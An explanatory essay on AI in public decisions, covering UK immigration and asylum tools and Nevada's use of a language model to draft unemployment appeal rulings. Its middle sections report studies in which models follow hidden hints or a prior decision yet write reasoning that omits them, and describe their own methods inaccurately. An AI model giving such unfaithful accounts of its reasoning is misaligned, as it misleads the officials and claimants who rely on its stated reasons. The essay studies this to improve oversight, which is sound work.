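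The new law treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using a computer to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling. But the complainant had asked why the department considered the tool profiling with a significant effect on people, so the department's documents may be inconsistent.

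Without recorded reasons, this test is very hard to apply to IPIC. The hasty official probably exercises no meaningful judgement and the careful one clearly does, but their acceptances leave the same records. A migrant couldn't prove that nobody had read his file, though the Home Office would also struggle to show otherwise. The migrant would also have to show that moving his case up the list was a significant decision in itself. The EU's highest court has ruled that a credit score can be such a decision when lenders rely on it heavily, but that ruling doesn't bind British courts.

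Huq points out that if the official does think about the case, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply, even when AI materially influenced the outcome. This makes some sense, since one purpose of the safeguards is to get a person to look at the case. But the person affected also loses the right to information about the decision, and a program's output can still mislead a conscientious official.

Two tools in asylum casework use GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. One summarises interviews with asylum seekers, and the other searches the Home Office's policy documents on their home countries. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the search tool was fully in use by July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026. In the summary tool's pilot, 9 percent of the summaries were too flawed to use. Caseworkers don't have to check the summaries against the interview transcripts.

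Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that the police arrested her twice, but the summary of the interview mentions only the first arrest. A caseworker considers the summary carefully and writes a detailed refusal that treats the arrest as an isolated incident. The human involvement is clearly meaningful, but the refusal rests on a mistake. The woman could have corrected it in one sentence, but applicants can't see the summaries. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that the Home Office gives asylum claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI does not make the decisions.

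The woman cannot examine the program's output or its part in the official's decision, although Busuioc considers both essential to accountability. In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion that the two tools are probably unlawful.

### The Tameside duty

An older rule of English law may fill part of this gap. It comes from a dispute about grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Tameside council, near Manchester, had agreed to replace its grammar schools with schools open to everyone. A new council, elected in 1976, decided to keep the grammar schools, but it had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

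The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against him. According to Huq, one of the judges, Lord Diplock, asked two questions. The first was whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, rather than whether the selection would be satisfactory. The second was whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

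This second requirement is the Tameside duty. Huq argues that it applies when an official relies on a machine's recommendation, and that the authority must inquire into the system as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The argument seems right in principle. A minister who acted on a report from an adviser he knew nothing about would be in a weak position if the report turned out to be wrong, and a program seems no different.

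The duty is not very demanding, though. Courts let the authority choose its inquiries, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. In a 2014 case, the High Court held that a missing fact must be so important that deciding without it is irrational. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests that courts review decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks judges can keep the existing standard, because once an authority relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to the decision. A court could adopt Huq's approach more easily because it requires no new test, but it would leave authorities a lot of discretion over how much checking is enough.

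### What an official would need to know

An official can meet a duty of this kind without understanding 500 decision trees. The minister in the Tameside case had to find out whether what he was relying on was true, which did not require a theory of education. An official relying on a program has to establish some fairly ordinary facts about it.

| What to find out | Rule-based tool such as IPIC | Learned model |
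|---|---|---|
| What question the output answers | Whose case to consider next | Whatever the developers trained it to predict |
| Which records it used | The entries that triggered the rule, and when staff last updated them | The person's entries, and the old cases it learned from |
| How often it is wrong about similar cases | How many recommendations fail a full check of the file | Error rates for similar people, and whether a score of 60 percent means 60 percent |
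| What it leaves out | Facts that no rule mentions | Facts that the model has no input for |

The first row corresponds to Lord Diplock's first question. IPIC may correctly identify a man's case as ready for action, but an official who treats this as a reason to remove him has answered the wrong question. An official who uses a learned model also has to know how far to trust its scores, since Amsterdam's greatly overstated the risk.

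Records are an obvious weakness in immigration enforcement. Privacy International refers to thousands of cases in which the Home Office's systems listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes similar trouble with Helios, a separate watch-list system that the department introduced in October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the previous system in real time, but only the owner of the original data could correct a record in Helios. Staff had no dedicated way to report errors and were told to leave personal information out of any report, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, they sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. Border officers wrongly detained people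 for extra checks because of inaccurate information. An authority that knows its records have such faults but lets staff act on them without checking would have some difficulty showing that it made reasonable inquiries.

Error rates need to be broken down by group to be useful. Suppose a tool makes recommendations about 100 people, 20 of whom have duplicate records. Ten recommendations are wrong, and eight of those concern people with duplicate records. The tool is then wrong for 40 percent of the people with duplicate records and 2.5 percent of the others. An official who knew only the overall error rate might reasonably trust the tool, but one who knew the rate for each group would know which files to read most carefully.

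The Home Office told the ICO that it checks all its data and business rules every year by taking a random sample. This might well satisfy a court under the existing standard, but whether it should satisfy one depends on what the checkers do. If they only confirm that each rule picked the records it was meant to pick, they are recalculating the result, and would miss a man whose appeal nobody had entered in the system. To find him, they would have to compare the recommendation with the full file and ask his lawyer about anything that seemed to be missing.

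Individual caseworkers can't do this research and shouldn't have to. The department could do it once for each rule and put the results on a single page beside the recommendation. The caseworker would still have to apply those results to the person's case and write down enough for someone else to see that she had.

The duty also helps only people who know they have something to challenge. People normally have at most three months to ask a court to review an official decision. A migrant whom IPIC selected may not learn within that time that the tool exists, and so would have no reason to ask what the Home Office knew about it.

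## Nevada's unemployment appeals: decisions drafted by a language model

Nevada's employment agency wants a language model run by Google to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, including the facts and the law. A state employee called a referee would sign or revise each draft. The person appealing would get a letter with reasons she can dispute, whereas British immigration staff can accept a program's recommendation without writing any reasons. But the model would produce both the outcome and the reasons, and experiments show that the reasons such models write often leave out something that changed the result.

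### How the model drafts a ruling

During the pandemic, unemployment claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, and the backlog of appeals grew to more than 40,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The state began working with Google in September 2023. Officials said referees took three hours on average to review a hearing and write a ruling, and that the model could produce one within five minutes (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*). The agency had already cleared most of the backlog by the time the state approved the contract in August 2024.

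The referee still holds the hearing, by video. Software transcribes it, and a program searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant passages. The model receives the transcript, these passages and the case documents, then drafts a ruling that approves, refuses or modifies the claim. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model work from the statute itself instead of its training text. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, a referee who disagrees with a draft revises it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

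Retrieval reduces mistakes but doesn't prevent them. When the agency tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in some documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

The contract requires the model's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, in nine cases out of ten. That figure is hard to interpret without the referees' own error rate, since the drafts might be better or worse than the decisions they replace. It is also hard to interpret without the share of appeals that fail. If 85 percent of claimants lost their appeals, a program that ruled against every claimant would almost meet the target.

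It is unclear when Nevada started using the tool. In May 2025 the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described it as already in use. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed that the tool had cut the time to a decision by up to 75 percent. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the agency planned to start using it "in the coming weeks", after poor accuracy had delayed it. A later opinion column in the same publication, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes it as rolled out. The 2025 claims may have rested on tests. None of these accounts gives a figure for how often referees change a draft, which would be the most useful evidence of how the system works.

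### What the critics object to

The agency expects a referee to spend 10 to 30 minutes reviewing each draft. Stanfield said a very simple ruling takes about 15 minutes to write by hand, so the tool would save little or no time on one of those, but at least two and a half hours on a three-hour ruling. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the agency can save the time it hopes for only if the review is very cursory.

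This criticism is too pessimistic about short hearings, because the referee was there and checking a page of text takes less time than writing one. It is fair for long hearings. A hearing can last five hours, and at 150 words a minute its transcript would be 45,000 words long. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take three hours, so a referee who finishes in 30 minutes must rely on memory for most of the facts.

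A mistake about the facts is also hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If a referee signs a draft containing an invented fact, the court may have to accept that fact.

State senator Dina Neal objects that the tool can be used without claimants' consent. The column adds that they can't opt out and may never learn that a model was involved. It exaggerates when it tells readers that a robot will decide their fate, since a referee hears every case and has the authority to reject the draft. The complaint about lack of notice is stronger, because claimants, like the migrants whom IPIC selects, can't question a tool they don't know about.

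### What a written reason adds, and what it hides

Suppose workers dismissed for misconduct are ineligible for unemployment benefits. A hotel dismisses Rosa, a housekeeper, after she misses three shifts. She testifies that she phoned each time and nobody answered, but her manager testifies that she never called. The model drafts a decision refusing her benefits on the grounds that she missed three shifts without notifying her employer and that this was misconduct.

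This is far more useful to her than Rotterdam's fraud score would have been, because it gives a fact she can dispute with her phone records and a rule her lawyer can look up. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a system that suggests a decision might produce a single risk score or paragraphs of text, and that the difference matters for governance.

But the model also generates the paragraphs, roughly one word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every word that could come next, and the program picks one. The sentence about Rosa's missed shifts came from the same kind of calculation as the outcome, and nothing in that calculation guarantees that the sentence describes what led to the refusal. The model might have drafted a refusal mainly because most of the earlier appeals that the search program found had been refused.

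Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Rosa's case therefore involves three different things: the calculation inside the network, the chain of thought, and the letter, which is the only one she receives.

The outcome can depend on the written reasons only if the draft puts them first, because a model that starts with the outcome writes every reason to fit it. Even when the reasons come first, the outcome may not depend on them, because a model can keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

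### Evidence on whether stated reasons are the real ones

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's stated reasoning faithful if it identifies every factor that was causally important to the answer and correctly describes how those factors worked together. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

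In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a series of questions whose correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose B on later questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. In their explanations, the models justified B using the content of the question and never mentioned the pattern.

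Those models lacked the training that newer ones get in working through problems step by step. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models with that training, using clues such as an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) then used the same six kinds of clue to test 12 models whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | Share of clue-driven answers where the reasoning acknowledged the clue |
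|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | about 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | about 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of the 12 (Young) | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of the 12 (Young) | 89.9% |

In Young's study, a keyword search found the acknowledgment in the working about 87.5 percent of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6 percent. This is the study's most relevant result for Nevada because a decision letter is much more like the final answer. If an improper factor changed the outcome of 100 appeals, and the same rates applied, it would appear in the working in about 87 cases and in the letter in about 29.

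Anthropic researchers have also compared a model's internal calculation with its own description of it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, including a component for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The answer was right, and the method it described would also have produced it, but the model had used a different method.

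In another of their cases, the model received a trigonometry problem with the clue that the answer was 4. It worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented the result as an ordinary derivation. A legal draft could go wrong in the same way. If something in the file points towards refusal, the model might describe the facts to support one, and a referee who checked only whether the conclusion followed from that description would find nothing wrong.

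### How far the results apply to current models

Anthropic's documentation for several later models reported that the test no longer worked because the models rarely used such clues. But *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that all 30 models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed clues to some extent. An automated system developed at Redwood Research ran the experiments, most of which a person had designed. The GPT-5.6 models followed misleading clues more often than most and rarely mentioned them.

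The models were also less likely to acknowledge a clue that pointed to the right answer than one that pointed to a wrong answer. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 points after the researchers removed questions the models would have answered correctly anyway on a second try. A shortcut that usually gives the right result may therefore be the hardest to notice, because neither the outcome nor the text gives a reader reason to look for it.

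These rates are less precise than they look. The Redwood Research team could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1, and the share of reasoning that counted as faithful depended heavily on which model graded the transcripts. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary might have left out an acknowledgment that the full reasoning contained. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that clue tests can exaggerate the problem.

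The results may not apply to appeals for a more basic reason. A model's reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and a model can often answer an exam question without writing out any reasoning. It might need to reason through an appeal with four witnesses and a disputed timeline, but it might not need to for a routine appeal.

However, every appeal file includes the decision the claimant is appealing against, which is very like a planted clue. In Young's tests, models acknowledged a clue least often, 35.5 percent of the time, when it was presented as their own earlier answer. An appeal is supposed to examine the case afresh, so a model that leaned towards the original decision would defeat the purpose, and its drafts would probably not reveal that it had done so.

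Nevada could check this cheaply by running 200 old appeals through the model with and without the original decision in the file. If 20 outcomes changed to refusals when the original decision was included, the agency would know that it was influencing the drafts, regardless of the reasons written in them. Each run would have to be repeated several times, because the model can produce different drafts from the same file.

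### Why the same file can produce different rulings

One cause is that the model chooses words randomly. Suppose Rosa's outcome depends on one word, and the model gives a 55 percent probability to a finding of misconduct and 45 percent to the opposite. Two runs on her file would disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495).

Engineers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, written T. With two possible words, the formula is

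Chance of "misconduct" = 0.55^(1/T) / (0.55^(1/T) + 0.45^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the program has a 55 percent chance of picking the likelier word. The chance rises to 60 percent at 0.5 and 88 percent at 0.1, and at zero the program always picks that word.

Even that does not guarantee identical text. Computer chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The effect is tiny and doesn't change most words, but if two words are almost tied, it can change which one the model writes. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

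The system also changes. Suppliers replace their models, and if the agency adds new rulings to Nevada's database of past appeals, a search that found one set of precedents for Rosa in March could find another in June. In its award entry, the agency says referees' decisions and feedback continually refine the tool, which may improve it but makes an old draft harder to reproduce. Matthew Dahl, who studied legal research tools at Yale, told Gizmodo that it isn't easy to take a snapshot of a model's decision-making and question it later.

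The Redwood Research experiments provide a rough measure of this variation. When a model answered a question wrongly, the researchers asked it again without any clue, for five attempts in total. The model got the answer right at least once in about 41 percent of cases. The models found these exam questions difficult, so the figure would probably be lower for routine appeals, but it might well be similar for close ones.

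An agency can remove much of the variation by storing the exact model version, instructions, retrieved passages and settings. Young used a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed for all 41,832 runs. To rule out rounding differences as well, the agency would need software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

This would let someone recalculate Rosa's ruling, but it would also hide how close it was. At a temperature of zero, the model would find misconduct every time, whether the probability of that finding was 55 percent or 99 percent. Running each file ten times at normal settings and showing the referee the results would be more informative. At 55 percent, the chance that all ten runs would agree is only 0.3 percent. A referee who saw them disagree could decide the case without a draft, or would at least know which finding to examine.

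Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the search program retrieves the wrong statute, all ten drafts may apply it.

### Checking the reasons against coded law

A computer can check some legal reasons. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a checker for the letters that California counties send to people who apply for CalFresh, the state's food-assistance program. A language model translates the program's regulations into logical statements, and the checker does the same with the county's explanation and the facts of the case. A program called a solver then determines whether all these statements can be true together.

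Suppose the income limit for one person is $2,000 a month, and a county refuses a man because his income of $1,900 is too high. The solver receives three statements:

1. A refusal for excess income requires an income above $2,000.
2. The man's income is $1,900.
3. The county refused him for excess income.

The statements cannot all be true, so the explanation fails the check. The solver also finds the smallest group of statements that conflict and links it to the relevant regulation, which gives the man a specific ground for appeal. But a failed check means only that the explanation doesn't justify the refusal. He might still be ineligible for some other reason, such as having too much in savings.

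Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tried the method on 50 cases from a public register of appeal decisions, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. It found breaches of the legal requirements in explanations that would look reasonable or complete to a human reader. The original files weren't available, so Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reconstructed the letters and facts from the appeal decisions. People are also more likely to appeal against a bad letter than a good one. The results therefore suggest that the method can find errors, but they don't show how common such errors are.

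A checker like this could have caught some of Nevada's early mistakes, such as a draft that applied a provision whose conditions the claimant didn't meet. It would help Rosa much less. The solver could confirm that a person dismissed for misconduct gets no benefits, but it couldn't determine whether Rosa called at all, or whether missing a shift after an unanswered phone call counts as misconduct. Somebody has to make those findings before the solver runs, and its result depends on them.

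A vague letter rarely contradicts anything, so a checker also needs rules about what a letter must contain. The translation of the law into code could also be wrong. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that language models often produce plausible but invalid logic unless their instructions restrict them to a fixed vocabulary. An official would therefore have to approve the coded rules, but only once for each regulation rather than once for each letter.

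Finally, the checker has no information about where the reasons came from. A draft could pass even if the model had started from the original decision and then found a lawful argument for it.

### Keeping a record of what the machine did

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Courts usually review an agency's decision on the record the agency compiled, and Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes extending that record to AI. He wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision and identify who was responsible for it.

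Under the proposal, each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it used in a decision, covering the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update to a system effectively amended the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would base their deference on whether the agency had audited its system properly, rather than on its general expertise.

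The rule on updates addresses a problem that an accuracy target would miss. Suppose Nevada tests two versions of its model on the same 200 appeals, and both get 180 right, meeting the 90 percent target. If the new version corrects six of the old one's mistakes but makes six new ones, 12 of the 200 people would get a different outcome. Over 10,000 appeals, that would be 600 people. If most of the changes involved the same issue, such as what counts as adequate notice to an employer, the update would in effect have changed the law on that issue without anybody deciding to.

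The proposal to defer to audits is more debatable. Caputo argues that agencies can reuse one evaluation across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. That is an advantage over asking a court to investigate the model in every appeal. But an audit measures how a system performs overall. Even if it showed that the model misstates facts in only 2 percent of drafts, the draft in Rosa's case could be one of them.

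Rosa would therefore also need a record of her own case: the transcript, the passages the search program found, the instructions to the model, the first draft and every change the referee made. The draft should link each factual finding to the line of the transcript it came from. If the finding that Rosa never phoned linked only to her manager's testimony, the referee could see at once that the draft had left out Rosa's own testimony.

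The agency should also keep the model's written reasoning if it can, since Young found that the reasoning was much more likely than the final answer to acknowledge a clue. The reasoning would be evidence of what influenced a draft, though far from proof, and the absence of a factor from it would prove very little. Nevada may not be able to get the full reasoning, because Google's Gemini models revealed only summaries of theirs in the Redwood Research experiments. A state that buys a drafting system could make access to the full reasoning a condition of the contract.

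### Can a correct letter stand on its own?

Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people can accept a system's authority without a mechanical account of every output. He suggests that an agency that can't explain individual decisions could publish stable principles for the system, send short letters with reasons in plain language, and offer a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered. Nevada already has some of this, because its model writes letters and a referee has heard the case.

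Abiri writes about whether the public regards an authority as legitimate, and a well-written letter can win acceptance even if it is inaccurate. Whether the letter is legally sufficient depends on what the decision required. If the income limit is $2,000 and the man's payslips show $2,100, the letter is sufficient by itself, because anyone can check the payslips against the rule, whether a clerk or a model wrote the first draft.

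Rosa's letter is different. Its legal argument is sound if she failed to notify the hotel, but the finding that she failed to is justified only if somebody had good reason to believe her manager over her. Courts sensibly leave such findings to the referee because he heard both witnesses, whereas the model only read a transcript. If the model made the finding and the referee signed it after a quick look, the court would be deferring to a judgment the referee never made. The letter wouldn't reveal this, since it would read the same if he had thought about the finding for an hour.

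The referee could resolve this by writing down his findings on the disputed facts before he opened the draft. In Rosa's case, that might take two minutes and one sentence on why he did or didn't believe her. If his finding matched the draft, the letter would contain a reason that a person had acted on, and if it didn't, he would know which part to rewrite. The agency would also learn how often the model and its referees disagree when neither has influenced the other, which it can't learn from drafts that referees have merely signed.

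Rosa would still have to know that this record existed. When Nevada was preparing to introduce the system in 2026, it was unclear whether the agency would tell claimants that a model had drafted their rulings.
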